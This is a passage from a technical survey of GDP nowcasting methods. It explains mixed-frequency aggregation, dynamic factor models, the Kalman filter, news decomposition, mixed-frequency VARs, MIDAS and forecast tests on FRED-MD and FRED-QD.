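This makes quarterly GDP the geometric mean of the three months, while the official figure corresponds to the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean keeps the equations linear, and the difference is normally tiny. Monthly levels of 100, 101 and 102 have an arithmetic mean of 101 and a geometric mean of 100.997. The difference is no longer negligible in a collapse. Levels of 100, 90 and 80 have an arithmetic mean of 90 and a geometric mean of 89.6.

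Quarterly growth is log Yₜ minus log Yₜ₋₃. Subtracting the same equation for three months earlier gives

yₜ = [(log Y*ₜ − log Y*ₜ₋₃) + (log Y*ₜ₋₁ − log Y*ₜ₋₄) + (log Y*ₜ₋₂ − log Y*ₜ₋₅)] / 3

Each difference in round brackets is a change over three months, so it is the sum of three monthly growth rates. Writing y* for monthly growth, the three sums are

y*ₜ + y*ₜ₋₁ + y*ₜ₋₂

y*ₜ₋₁ + y*ₜ₋₂ + y*ₜ₋₃

y*ₜ₋₂ + y*ₜ₋₃ + y*ₜ₋₄

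The growth rate y*ₜ₋₂ appears in all three, its neighbours in two, and the outer months in one. Dividing by three gives

yₜ = ⅓y*ₜ + ⅔y*ₜ₋₁ + y*ₜ₋₂ + ⅔y*ₜ₋₃ + ⅓y*ₜ₋₄

For the second quarter, the weights are ⅓ on growth in June, ⅔ on May, 1 on April, ⅔ on March and ⅓ on February. They add up to 3, so steady growth of 0.2 percent a month gives 0.6 percent for the quarter, or 2.4 percent at an annual rate. The monthly growth rates are unknowns in these models, whereas a bridge equation applies the same weights to an indicator's published or forecast monthly growth rates.

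A third of the total weight falls on February and March, before the second quarter begins. Suppose GDP is flat in every month except March, when it rises 0.9 percent. The rise adds 0.3 percent to first-quarter growth, because it lifts only one of that quarter's three months. It adds 0.6 percent to second-quarter growth, because all three months of the second quarter are higher than January and February. The official second-quarter figure would be 2.4 percent at an annual rate, even though GDP did not grow between March and June. Data for February and March therefore help to nowcast the second quarter before any figure for April exists.

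Some papers use the weights 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 instead. Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin (2010), in *Nowcasting*, do so because they treat quarterly GDP as the sum of its months. The choice does not affect the nowcast, but it makes the monthly growth series a third as large, so steady growth of 0.6 percent a quarter corresponds to 0.067 a month. Multiplying the series by three gives monthly GDP growth.

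The weights also depend on what the quarterly figure measures. They apply to inflation if the quarterly price index is an average of monthly ones, as in FRED-QD. *Now-casting and the real-time data flow* (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2013) explains that if a series is measured at the end of the quarter, its quarterly change is the sum of the three monthly changes.

A quarterly figure of 0.6 percent is consistent with 0.2 percent in every month and with countless other monthly paths, so the forecaster needs monthly indicators to tell them apart. Jung (2025), in *Temporal Disaggregation of GDP*, does this in two steps, first estimating monthly growth from indicators and then making the smallest adjustment that satisfies the equation above in every quarter. State-space models do both steps at once.

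### The dynamic factor model

The most common state-space model for nowcasting is the dynamic factor model. With one lag, it is

xₜ = μ + Λfₜ + eₜ

fₜ = Afₜ₋₁ + uₜ

y*ₜ = μ_y + λ_y fₜ + e_y,ₜ

The first line is the diffusion index equation for the monthly indicators, with their average values, μ, added. The second line is the transition equation, where the matrix A measures how much of this month's factors carries over to the next month and uₜ is the new shock. The third line gives monthly GDP growth the same structure as any other series, with its own average μ_y, coefficients λ_y and specific movement e_y,ₜ. The five-month equation connects y* to the published quarterly figure. Because it covers the current month and the previous four, the model has to include the factors for all five months.

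Bańbura and her co-authors also let each series' specific movements follow their own autoregression, so a series that has been unusually strong relative to the factors can stay that way for a while.

Using data for 1959–1998, Mariano and Murasawa estimated a small one-factor version with real GDP and four monthly indicators: payroll employment, personal income without transfer payments, industrial production, and manufacturing and trade sales. They set GDP's coefficient to 1 so that the factor was in units of monthly GDP growth. When the factor was one percentage point higher, industrial production grew 2.1 points faster and employment 0.5 points faster. About 56% of the factor carried over from one month to the next. Their index of the economy had a correlation of 0.98 with one they built from the four monthly series alone. Adding GDP therefore hardly changed the path of the index, but it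 meant the index could be read as an estimate of monthly GDP.

Larger versions often have several factors. The 2010 euro-area model by Bańbura and colleagues has 26 main indicators and three factors. A global factor affects all the series, a second affects only real variables, such as production, and a third affects only nominal variables, such as prices. The real and nominal factors capture movements that similar series share with each other but not with the rest of the economy. Without them, several related series released early could have too much influence on the global factor.

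Forecasters estimate these models in one of two ways. The two-step method first extracts factors in the standard way, by calculating principal components, from the months in which every series has a value. It uses these factors to estimate the coefficients, then re-estimates the factors on all the data. Maximum likelihood with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between estimating the coefficients and the factors, with a correction for the uncertainty in the factors, until the results stop changing. Bańbura and Modugno (2010), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of factor models on data sets*, adapted the algorithm to panels with any pattern of gaps, including series that start late.

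McCracken and Ng's procedure for filling gaps in FRED-MD also alternates between estimating the factors and the missing values, but it uses only the relations between series in the same month. The transition equation in a state-space model adds information from earlier months, including when a month has few published figures.

### The Kalman filter and the ragged edge

Given the coefficients, the Kalman filter estimates the factors month by month. It first predicts this month's factors from last month's:

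f̂ₜ|ₜ₋₁ = Af̂ₜ₋₁

It then corrects the prediction with the figures published for the month. If the specific movements do not persist, the correction is

f̂ₜ = f̂ₜ|ₜ₋₁ + Kₜ(xₜ − μ − Λf̂ₜ|ₜ₋₁)

Kₜ = PₜΛ′(ΛPₜΛ′ + R)⁻¹

The term in brackets in the first line is the difference between the published figures and the values that the predicted factors imply. Kₜ, the Kalman gain, determines how much that difference changes the factor estimates. Pₜ is the variance of the prediction error for the factors, and R is the variance of the movements specific to each series. The gain is large when the factors are uncertain and the series is not very noisy.

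If a series has no value for the month, the filter drops its row from xₜ, μ, Λ and R and uses the others. If no series has a value, the filter keeps its prediction uncorrected. GDP has a row only in the last month of each quarter. Mixed frequencies and the ragged edge are therefore the same problem in this framework, and one set of coefficients works for every date in the quarter.

Programs handle missing values in different ways. Mariano and Murasawa replace the missing value with zero and set its coefficients on the states to zero. Others give it an infinite error variance or drop it from that month's list of observations. In each case, the missing value has no influence on the estimate.

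A second calculation, the Kalman smoother, works backwards from the latest month and uses later data to improve the estimates for earlier months. A nowcast needs it because quarterly growth depends partly on months that are already over.

The filter also gives a variance for each estimate, which the forecaster can use to calculate a margin of error. Bańbura and colleagues caution that this variance is right only if the model is well specified and its errors follow a normal distribution. They judged the uncertainty of their own nowcasts from past forecast errors instead.

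### One release, step by step

Suppose it is mid-June and the Federal Reserve is about to publish industrial production for May. The numbers in this example are invented. There is one factor, and half of its value carries over from each month to the next. Monthly GDP growth is 0.2 percent plus the factor. Industrial production grows by 0.2 percent plus twice the factor, plus noise with a variance of 0.24. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that earlier data show the factor's exact value through April, when it was 0.2.

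The prediction for May is half of 0.2, or 0.1, with a variance of 0.04. The model therefore implies that production grew by 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 percent. The published figure is −0.1 percent, a surprise of −0.5 percentage points. The gain is

K = (0.04 × 2) / (2² × 0.04 + 0.24) = 0.2

so the estimate of May's factor falls by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, to zero. June's is half of May's, so it falls to zero as well.

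| Month | Weight in second-quarter growth | Factor before the release | Factor after the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | ⅓ | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| March | ⅔ | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| April | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| May | ⅔ | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| June | ⅓ | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Average growth contributes 0.6 percent to the quarter. Adding the weighted factors gives 0.88 percent before the release and 0.80 percent after it, or 3.5 and 3.2 percent at annual rates.

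The release has a weight of 0.67, so each percentage point of surprise in May's production changes the annualised nowcast by 0.67 points. The surprise of −0.5 therefore produces the revision of −0.33. If production had grown by 0.4 percent, the nowcast would have stayed at 3.5. Growth of 0.3 percent would have lowered it slightly, even though that is above production's average growth of 0.2 percent.

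### Splitting a revision into news

Bańbura and Modugno extended this calculation to several series released at once. In the notation of Bańbura and colleagues, simplified here, the change in the nowcast is

new nowcast − old nowcast = Σⱼ bⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ | Ω])

where Ω is the dataset before the release, E[xⱼ | Ω] is the model's forecast of series j from that dataset, and bⱼ is the weight of series j. They call the difference between the published figure and its forecast the news. Once the filter has settled down, the weights depend on the model's coefficients and on which figures are missing, but not on the figures themselves.

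A series can also have a small weight simply because similar data came out earlier. Suppose a second indicator for May has the same average, coefficient and noise as production, and also shows −0.1 percent. If it comes out a day after production, the model's forecast for it is 0.2 rather than 0.4, because the estimate of May's factor has fallen to zero. The news is then −0.3. The weight drops from 0.67 to 0.48 because the factor is less uncertain than before, so the nowcast falls by only 0.14 points. If both figures come out on the same day, the total revision is the same, 0.48 points, but each accounts for half of it.

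Bańbura and her co-authors used the decomposition to track their forecast of euro-area GDP growth for the fourth quarter of 2008, which they updated twice a month from July 2008 to January 2009. The forecast hardly changed at first. The October business and consumer surveys, the earliest data on real activity in that quarter, led to the first large cut, and every later group of releases lowered the forecast further. News from production and other hard data became more important as the quarter went on. Prices, money and interest rates contributed little. The exercise reproduced the publication delays but used revised data.

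The formula also leaves out data revisions and new coefficient estimates, both of which change a nowcast in practice. The authors assume that old figures stay the same, but a U.S. jobs report usually revises earlier months. They also kept the coefficients fixed throughout the sequence, so a forecaster who re-estimates the model has to account separately for the effect of the new coefficients.

A bridge equation gives a cruder measure of news because it forecasts each indicator only from its own past, and MIDAS gives no measure of news at all. Bańbura and colleagues regard having a forecast for every series as a major advance over bridge equations, because policymakers want to know why a nowcast changed as well as by how much. The New York Fed's published nowcast uses a dynamic factor model to explain these changes.

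### The mixed-frequency VAR

A factor model assumes that series affect each other only through a few common factors. A vector autoregression (VAR) drops that assumption and lets each variable depend on the past values of all the variables. Schorfheide and Song (2013), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a Mixed-Frequency VAR*, set up such a model at monthly frequency:

zₜ = c + Φ₁zₜ₋₁ + … + Φₚzₜ₋ₚ + uₜ

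The vector zₜ contains eleven variables, including GDP, unemployment, prices and the federal funds rate. Each matrix Φ has 121 coefficients, one for the effect of each variable on each of the eleven, itself included, and p is the number of lags. GDP is in logarithms, not growth rates, so the measurement equation averages the three months. The model never differences the series, so it doesn't need the five-month weights.

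The number of coefficients is a problem. With six lags, each equation has 6 × 11 + 1 = 67 coefficients, and the whole model has 737. A VAR with GDP and all 126 series in FRED-MD would have 96,901 coefficients, with 763 in each equation to be estimated from about 800 months of data. Least squares could fit past data almost perfectly and still forecast badly. A one-factor model of the same series has about 510 parameters, including the variances.

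Schorfheide and Song deal with this by Bayesian shrinkage, which combines the data with a prior, a starting belief about the coefficients. They use a version of the Minnesota prior, which starts from the assumption that every variable follows a random walk, so the best forecast of next month's value is this month's. A variable's coefficient on its own first lag starts at 1, and all the others start at 0. The estimates move away from these values only if the data provide enough evidence.

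For a single coefficient that starts at 0, the calculation is

combined estimate = least-squares estimate × τ² / (τ² + s²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the prior and s the standard error of the least-squares estimate. Suppose that the estimated effect of last month's interest rate on GDP is 0.30 and τ is 0.1. With a standard error of 0.2, the combined estimate is 0.06. With a standard error of 0.05, it is 0.24. Shrinkage removes most of an imprecise estimate and keeps most of a precise one.

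If τ is very large, the result is close to least squares, and if it is very small, the model forecasts little more than random walks. A few settings control the strength of the prior for the whole model. Schorfheide and Song choose the values that maximise the marginal data density, the probability that the model and prior together assign to the observed data. This criterion penalises a loose prior that spreads probability over many implausible outcomes.

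Because monthly GDP is unknown, they estimate it together with the coefficients by Gibbs sampling, which alternates between two random draws:

1. Given a complete monthly path for GDP, draw a set of VAR coefficients. This is an ordinary Bayesian regression.
2. Given those coefficients, draw a new monthly path for GDP that agrees with the official quarterly figures and fits the monthly data.

After many rounds, the draws show the range of coefficients and monthly paths that are consistent with the data. Running the model forward from each draw gives a distribution of forecasts that reflects uncertainty about both the coefficients and future shocks. The method also estimates monthly GDP. Tests on archived vintages, covered later, measure how much the monthly data improve the forecasts.

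### Hierarchical penalties for larger systems

A VAR can also combine monthly and quarterly data without any unobserved months. In the stacked version, each period is a quarter, and every monthly series becomes three quarterly series, one for each month of the quarter. Standard regression methods apply because there is no hidden GDP series to estimate, but stacking adds many variables. With one quarterly and one monthly series, a single lag requires a 4 × 4 matrix of coefficients. With GDP and the 126 series in FRED-MD, the matrix is 379 × 379, so 143,641 coefficients must be estimated from about 270 quarters of data.

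Hecq, Ternes and Wilms (2022), in *Hierarchical Regularizers for Mixed-Frequency Vector Autoregressions*, reduce that number with a penalty that favours recent data. In the equation for GDP, for example, the third month of the previous quarter comes before the second month, and the second before the first. The penalty uses nested groups. For one indicator, with coefficients b₃, b₂ and b₁ on the third, second and first months, a simple form is

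√(b₁² + b₂² + b₃²) + √(b₁² + b₂²) + |b₁|

A coefficient of 0.3 on the third month alone adds 0.3 to the penalty, while the same coefficient on the first month alone adds 0.9, because b₁ is in all three terms. Older data therefore have to improve the fit more to stay in the equation. The sparse-group LASSO that Babii and co-authors apply to a single MIDAS equation also groups the coefficients by indicator, but its penalty doesn't rank them by age.

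Hecq et al. compare their ranking with an Almon curve that declines with age and with the Minnesota prior, which also treats distant lags differently from recent ones. Their penalty does not force the coefficients to follow a particular curve, which helps if the relevant months differ between indicators. But the ranking can be wrong, and if the first month of a quarter is more informative than the third, the penalty makes that harder to detect.

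The lagged coefficients describe how last quarter's data predict this quarter, which gives a forecast rather than a nowcast. For the current quarter, Hecq and colleagues use the correlations between the equations' errors. If the unexpected part of retail sales in a given month tends to move with the unexpected part of GDP in the same quarter, retail sales are useful for a nowcast. Hecq and colleagues set weak correlations to zero and build an index of current GDP growth from the remaining series.

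### When MIDAS gives the same forecast

A state-space model and a MIDAS regression can look very different and still put the same weights on the data. Bai, Ghysels and Wright (2009), in *State Space Models and MIDAS Regressions*, show this first for a model with one factor and one monthly indicator, whose errors do not persist. Let ρ be the share of the factor that carries over each month and κ the Kalman gain after the filter has settled down. The forecast of the quarterly series h quarters ahead, using only the monthly indicator, is

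ŷₜ₊ₕ = ρ³ʰκ[xₜ + (ρ − ρκ)xₜ₋₁ + (ρ − ρκ)²xₜ₋₂ + …]

Each month's weight is ρ − ρκ times that of the following month. An exponential Almon curve with θ₂ = 0 and θ₁ = log(ρ − ρκ) gives exactly the same pattern. For example, if ρ is 0.8 and κ is 0.5, the weight falls by 60 percent with each month further back, and θ₁ is −0.92. MIDAS can estimate this rate of decline directly, without requiring values for the factor's persistence or the variances.

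If the forecaster also uses past values of the quarterly series, a MIDAS regression with two layers of weights, one within quarters and one across them, again gives an exact match when ρ is positive. The proofs assume that the quarterly series equals the monthly one in the last month of the quarter. GDP is an average over three months, so the exact result may not hold for it.

With persistent errors or a second factor, the match is only approximate. Bai and colleagues calculated the best MIDAS approximation for many combinations of parameters. The weights sometimes differed noticeably when persistence was extreme, but the forecast-error variances were practically equal in every case.

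However, MIDAS can be more accurate when the state-space model is wrong. In another set of calculations, two factors drove the data but the Kalman filter assumed one. Outside the extreme cases, MIDAS almost always did better, with an error variance 10 to 20 percent lower on average (about 5 to 11 percent in RMSE) and 42 percent lower in the best case. A MIDAS regression needs no assumption about the number of factors, so this mistake cannot affect it in the same way.

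These gains are probably an upper estimate of what a forecaster would see. The comparison used MIDAS weights chosen to suit the true two-factor process, as if there were unlimited data, while the filter had to use the wrong model. With actual data, the MIDAS weights would also have estimation errors, and a forecaster could test for a second factor. The paper's application to U.S. GDP growth, on revised data for 1979 to early 2009, did not show a consistent advantage for MIDAS either. It used nine monthly indicators, one at a time. MIDAS was more accurate with the term spread (the gap between long and short interest rates) and consumer expectations, and the Kalman filter was more accurate with personal income and manufacturing. Results for the other indicators were mixed and mostly close.

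*State Space Models and MIDAS Regressions* (Bai, Ghysels and Wright, 2013) concludes that MIDAS and the Kalman filter give similar forecasts and that the Kalman filter is a bit more accurate in most cases, although the draft favoured MIDAS. Schorfheide and Song also cite a 2011 comparison by Kuzin, Marcellino and Schumacher that found no clear winner between MIDAS and mixed-frequency VARs for euro-area GDP. Accuracy alone is therefore a weak reason to choose either approach. A joint model is worth the extra work if the forecaster wants consistent forecasts of GDP, inflation and unemployment, or needs to explain each revision. For a GDP nowcast from one or two indicators, MIDAS works nearly as well with far fewer assumptions.

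Both approaches usually keep their coefficients constant, so their forecasts can become less accurate when the relation between the indicators and GDP changes. To allow for such changes, McAlinn (2018), in *Dynamic Mixed Frequency Synthesis for Economic Nowcasting*, turns each monthly series into a separate probability forecast of GDP growth and combines the forecasts with weights that can drift over time. The weights also correct for biases in the individual forecasts and for the overlap between them.

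Computing time used to be another argument for MIDAS. Bai and her co-authors wrote in their draft that the Kalman filter was practical only for a small set of series. The EM algorithm has since made it routine to estimate large factor models, and by 2013 Schorfheide and Song could estimate their eleven-variable VAR quickly with ordinary MATLAB code.

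## Tests on revised data: predictors of GDP and unemployment

Most of the evidence on FRED-MD and FRED-QD comes from pseudo-out-of-sample tests, which use revised data. The forecasts in this section start from complete months or quarters and cover the next period and beyond, without any data from the quarter in progress. Tests on archived vintages, covered later, show whether the results also hold in real time.

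### What the series have in common

Nearly all these tests involve factors, which researchers usually estimate as principal components. They first apply the transformation codes and rescale every series to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the series that explains the most of their total variation. The second explains the most of what remains, and so on. For example, if there are only two series and their correlation is 0.6, the first component is their sum, which explains 80 percent of the variation, and the second is their difference, which explains the other 20 percent.

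An extra factor always explains a little more, so the researcher needs a rule for when to stop. McCracken and Ng use a criterion that Ng had developed with the economist Jushan Bai. Each factor carries a penalty of

[(N + T) / NT] × log(min(N, T))

where N is the number of series and T the number of periods. The rule minimises the logarithm of the unexplained variation plus these penalties. For 248 series and 242 quarters the penalty is about 0.045, which means that another factor has to reduce the unexplained variation by at least 4.4 percent. The seventh factor in FRED-QD lowers it from 53.1 to 50.4 percent of the total, a reduction of 5 percent, and the rule stops there. A closely related criterion picks eight factors for FRED-MD.

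| Factor | FRED-MD: share of variation and main series | FRED-QD: share of variation and main series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9%: employment, industrial production | 19.9%: employment, industrial production |
| 2 | 6.9%: interest-rate spreads | 8.3%: interest-rate spreads, housing permits |
| 3 | 6.6%: consumer prices | 7.3%: consumer prices |
| 4 | 5.1%: interest rates, housing | 4.7%: government and service employment |
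| 5 | 4.1%: interest rates, housing permits | 3.7%: productivity, hours, help-wanted index |
| 6 | 3.6%: consumer-goods output, inventories | 3.0%: consumer credit, unit labor costs |
| 7 | 2.9%: share prices | 2.7%: policy uncertainty, household wealth |
| 8 | 2.4%: exchange rates | None |
| All | 47.6% | 49.7% |

The first three factors are nearly the same in both databases and are easy to interpret as activity, spread and price factors. In FRED-QD, the activity factor alone explains 84 percent of the variation in private employment growth and 77 percent of the variation in changes in the unemployment rate. The spread factor follows the gap between long-term interest rates and the federal funds rate, along with housing permits and starts. These series are forward-looking because builders take out permits before they build, and long-term rates depend on what investors expect short-term rates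 to do. The smaller factors are harder to interpret, and a stricter criterion that guards against outliers excludes them.

Individual series differ widely from the averages. In the 2015 version of FRED-MD, McCracken and Ng found that the eight factors explained more than half of the variation in 68 of the 134 series, but no more than a tenth in 22 others. Three of the ten series most closely tied to the activity factor were purchasing managers' indexes that are no longer in the database, so the factor estimated from a current file depends even more on employment and production.

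A few quarters also have an outsized influence on the estimated factors. McCracken and Ng measured each quarter's contribution with a leverage score. Six quarters (one in 1975, two in 1980 and three from late 2008 to mid-2009) account for 20 percent of the total, compared with 2.5 percent if all quarters had equal influence. The factors therefore largely describe how the series move together in a severe recession or the recovery from one.

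### The FRED-QD factor test

Explaining the variation in 248 series does not guarantee a good forecast of GDP. To test this, McCracken and Ng added factors to an AR benchmark with four lags, the AR(4):

yₜ₊ₕ = α + β₁yₜ + β₂yₜ₋₁ + β₃yₜ₋₂ + β₄yₜ₋₃ + δ′fₜ + εₜ₊ₕ

Here fₜ contains one or more of the seven factors and h is one or four quarters. McCracken and Ng tried all 127 possible combinations of the factors. They estimated each equation on a rolling window of about 26 years, dropping the oldest quarter each time they added a new one. The forecasts cover 1985 to 2018, with 134 for h = 1 and 128 for h = 4.

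They ran each model twice, once with the standard transformation codes and once with codes that a statistical test chose. The test picked a code for each series from the data in the window, so the codes could change over time. Counting both versions, there are 254 models with factors and two without. The benchmark is always the AR(4) with standard codes.

| Target and horizon | Benchmark's RMSE | Best relative RMSE | Factors in the best model | Models significantly better than the benchmark, of 254 |
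|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, one quarter | 0.54% | 0.94 | 1, 2, 5, 7 | 60 |
| GDP, four quarters | 1.65% | 0.86 | 1, 2 (tested codes) | 96 |
| Unemployment, one quarter | 0.20 points | 0.83 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 138 |
| Unemployment, four quarters | 0.85 points | 0.75 | 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 142 |

The gains in GDP forecasts are small. One quarter ahead, the benchmark's typical error is 0.54 percent, or about 2.2 percentage points at an annual rate, and the best model lowers the annualized error to about 2.0 points. Over four quarters, the typical error in the level of GDP falls from 1.65 to 1.42 percent. Unemployment forecasts improve more. Four quarters ahead, their typical error falls from 0.85 to 0.64 percentage points, a difference that would matter to a central bank. One quarter ahead, it falls only from 0.20 to 0.16 points, because unemployment moves slowly and the benchmark is already accurate.

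The spread factor seems to matter most. For each target and horizon, McCracken and Ng list the ten most accurate models. Of these 40, 31 use the standard codes, and all 31 include the spread factor. Several of the best unemployment models leave out the activity factor, possibly because lags of unemployment already contain much of the same information.

The standard codes mostly did better for forecasts of GDP and unemployment, while the tested codes mostly did better for prices. GDP four quarters ahead is an exception, with seven of the ten best models, including the winner, using the tested codes. The best model with standard codes for this forecast has a relative RMSE of 0.89. Estimated over the whole sample with the tested codes, the second factor follows consumer prices instead of interest-rate spreads, so "factors 1 and 2" means something different in this forecast's row of the table.

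### The best of 254 models

A relative RMSE of 0.94 is weaker evidence for the best of 254 models than for a model chosen in advance, and a forecaster in 1985 could not have known that factors 1, 2, 5 and 7 would forecast best. If 127 models all had the same true accuracy as the benchmark, and chance moved each one's measured relative RMSE independently with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of them would score about 0.92 on average. Its apparent 8 percent advantage would disappear in the next sample. The real models share factors, so chance affects them similarly and the exaggeration is smaller, but it doesn't vanish.

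One way around the problem is to look at combinations that a forecaster might have chosen beforehand. For GDP one quarter ahead, the activity and spread factors alone give a relative RMSE of 0.95, and all seven factors together give 0.94. For unemployment four quarters ahead, all seven give 0.76. These figures are almost the same as the best results, so selection cannot account for much of the gain in either case. The best figure for GDP four quarters ahead is less reliable, because it also depends on an unusual choice of codes.

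For GDP one quarter ahead, 57 of the 127 models with standard codes passed a test at the 5 percent level, compared with only three of the 127 with tested codes. If no model had a real advantage, about six of 127 would pass by chance. The overlap between models makes these counts hard to interpret exactly, but 57 is well above what chance would normally produce.

McCracken and Ng also used the model confidence set, a method that accounts for the number of comparisons. It starts with all 256 models, including the two without factors, and removes those that are significantly less accurate than others until no further removal is justified. They set the significance level at 25 percent, which makes it fairly easy to remove a model. For forecasts one quarter ahead, 66 models remained for unemployment and all 256 remained for GDP.

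The 256 models may still differ in accuracy, but 134 quarters are too few to separate them when GDP growth is so erratic and the best model is only 6 percent more accurate than the benchmark. That result is consistent with the 57 successful tests, each of which compared a single model with the benchmark and made no allowance for the others. A forecaster can reasonably conclude that factors probably help a little in predicting next quarter's GDP, but has no statistical basis for preferring one combination over another.

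### Monthly production and employment

FRED-MD has no GDP, so McCracken and Ng tested its factors on industrial production and payroll employment. They compared an autoregression with the same equation plus the activity factor, and then added the spread factor. The target was average growth over the next 1, 6 or 12 months. Unlike in the quarterly test, each estimate used all the data since 1960. They reported ratios of mean squared errors, converted here to relative RMSEs:

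| Forecast period | Months ahead | Production: activity factor against AR | Employment: activity factor against AR | Production: effect of adding spread factor | Employment: effect of adding spread factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2014 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 1970–2014 | 6 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 1970–2014 | 12 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 1990–2014 | 1 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
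| 1990–2014 | 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| 1990–2014 | 12 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| 2008–2014 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| 2008–2014 | 6 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1.09 | 1.15 |
| 2008–2014 | 12 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 1.08 | 1.17 |

The last two columns compare the model that has both factors with the one that has only the activity factor.

The activity factor improves forecasts in almost every case. The gains for production are steady at 2 to 8 percent, while those for employment reach 34 percent in year-ahead forecasts for 2008–2014, a period that included a deep recession and a slow recovery. However, McCracken and Ng chose the number of lags once, using data up to 2003, so the forecasts for earlier years drew partly on later data.

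The spread factor improved forecasts of production over the whole period, but after 1990 it made forecasts 6 and 12 months ahead clearly worse. Yet the best quarterly models with standard codes all contain it. The estimation windows may explain part of this difference. The quarterly models used a rolling window, which gradually drops the 1960s and 1970s, while the monthly equations kept those decades, so an outdated relation between interest rates and activity could have worsened the later monthly forecasts. The quarterly list also includes only the best models, so it would omit models in which the factor did badly. Whatever the explanation, the spread factor is a less dependable predictor than the quarterly list suggests.

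The choice of database hardly affects these results. McCracken and Ng repeated the forecasts with factors from two versions of the older commercial dataset, and the differences in mean squared error were usually no more than 2 percent.

### A few indicators or many

A factor puts some weight on every series, while the LASSO and its relatives, described earlier for MIDAS regressions, keep only some of them. Economists call the first approach dense and the second sparse, and disagree about which suits economic data. If a handful of indicators were enough, a forecaster could ignore the other 120.

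Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, tried to estimate from the data whether a predictive model should be sparse or dense. Their Bayesian regression has two unknown settings, the probability that a predictor belongs in the equation and the typical size of the included predictors' coefficients. A low probability gives a sparse model, while a high probability with small coefficients gives a dense one. They estimated both settings in six applications from macroeconomics, finance and microeconomics, including a forecast of U.S. industrial production from FRED-MD.

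In most of the applications, the evidence was spread over many models, often with a large number of predictors, rather than concentrated on a single sparse model. Giannone and his co-authors use the phrase "illusion of sparsity" because a method that can only produce short lists will produce one whether or not the data support it. Correlated predictors make this worse. If payrolls, hours and production all fall together, a LASSO may keep payrolls in one sample and hours in the next, and both equations will forecast about equally well. The short list is then weak evidence of which series matter.

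Fava and Lopes (2021) replied in *The illusion of the illusion of sparsity*. They re-estimated the model with different prior assumptions about the coefficients and found that the apparent degree of sparsity changed. A prior that shrinks coefficients strongly can let the model keep many predictors with little penalty, so the dense result may partly reflect the prior. This weakens the claim that economic data are dense, but it doesn't establish that a few indicators suffice. Both papers support caution about reading meaning into a list of selected variables.

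A dense method can still do better with fewer series. Boivin and Ng (2006), in *Are More Data Always Better for Factor Analysis?*, found that factors from as few as 40 pre-screened series often forecast as well as or better than factors from all 147. More series can hurt because some are mostly noise, which makes the factors less precise, and others nearly duplicate series already in the panel. For instance, adding ten regional housing series to a panel with one national housing series pulls the factors towards housing, although the new series add little information about the economy as a whole.

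McCracken and Ng concede a case for dropping the FRED-MD series that the factors barely explain, such as real-estate loans and the production of fuels. In FRED-QD, the 125 series that correspond to those Stock and Watson used for their factors give four factors, while the full panel gives seven. McCracken and Ng report that the first two factors from the full panel have correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 with those from the original Stock–Watson data, but the next two have correlations of only about 0.70. The extra series therefore leave the activity and spread factors almost unchanged and mainly affect the small factors, whose value for forecasting is doubtful.

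In *Forecasting Economic Time Series Using Targeted Predictors*, Bai and Ng (2008) keep only the series that help to predict the target, then extract factors from them. The method is a compromise between the two approaches, since the first step is sparse and the second dense. McCracken and Ng cite it mainly to explain their results for inflation, which their activity factor stopped helping to predict after 1990. But the factor from the whole panel already helped to predict production and employment.

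#### Shrinking instead of cutting

Principal components involve an abrupt choice of their own. The forecaster keeps the first few components at full strength and discards all the rest. Ridge regression, another dense method, keeps every component but shrinks the coefficients of the weaker ones. It multiplies the least-squares coefficient on component j by

μⱼ / (μⱼ + λ)

where μⱼ is the variation that the component explains and λ is the penalty. If λ is 5 on the same scale, a component with 20 units of variation keeps 80 percent of its coefficient, one with 8 units keeps 62 percent and one with 2 units keeps 29 percent. Nothing hinges on whether the right number of factors is four or seven.

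Boot and Keijsers forecast the whole range of series in FRED-MD and FRED-QD to compare principal components with ridge regression and random projections. Random projections replace the predictors with a small number of randomly weighted sums and average the forecasts over many random draws. When the estimation window had more periods than there were predictors, principal components gave the most accurate forecasts for only about 10 percent of the series. When the window had a third as many periods as there were predictors, the share rose to nearly 40 percent. The share was also higher in quarterly data (19 percent) than in monthly data (7 to 13 percent).

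These figures count wins without measuring their size, so the margins may be small. Still, they support gradual shrinkage as a default for monthly data, where windows are long. This is consistent with the paper's theory. When the factors are weak, meaning they drive only part of the panel, ridge regression and random projections should perform worse relative to principal components as the sample gets shorter relative to the number of series. A quarterly GDP equation estimated on 20 years of data is close to this case, with 80 observations and 245 predictors.

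### Machine learning

Factor models and ridge regression are linear. Random forests, neural networks and similar methods can also capture thresholds and interactions, such as an interest-rate spread that matters only when it turns negative. In *How is machine learning useful for macroeconomic forecasting?*, Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2022) changed one feature of the forecasting method at a time to separate the effect of nonlinearity from the effects of shrinkage, the choice of settings and the loss function. They used FRED-MD to forecast industrial production, unemployment and three other monthly targets for 1980 to 2017, up to two years ahead.

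Nonlinearity was the most valuable feature, particularly with many predictors, but the ordinary factor model remained the best way of compressing the data. On this evidence, machine learning is useful for relating the target to the factors more flexibly, and less useful for replacing the factors.

A newer study shows how much the answer varies by target and period. Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, used FRED-QD with four lags and several moving averages of each series. He re-estimated the models every two years on all data since 1961 and tested them on 51 quarters, from the second quarter of 2007 to the end of 2019. The methods include:

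- a factor model, which adds four factors to the AR(4);
- ridge regression and kernel ridge regression, its nonlinear version;
- a random forest, which averages 500 decision trees, each grown on a different part of the data;
- LGB+, his own boosting method, which builds the forecast in small steps and chooses at each step between a tree and a linear correction;
- a neural network with three layers;
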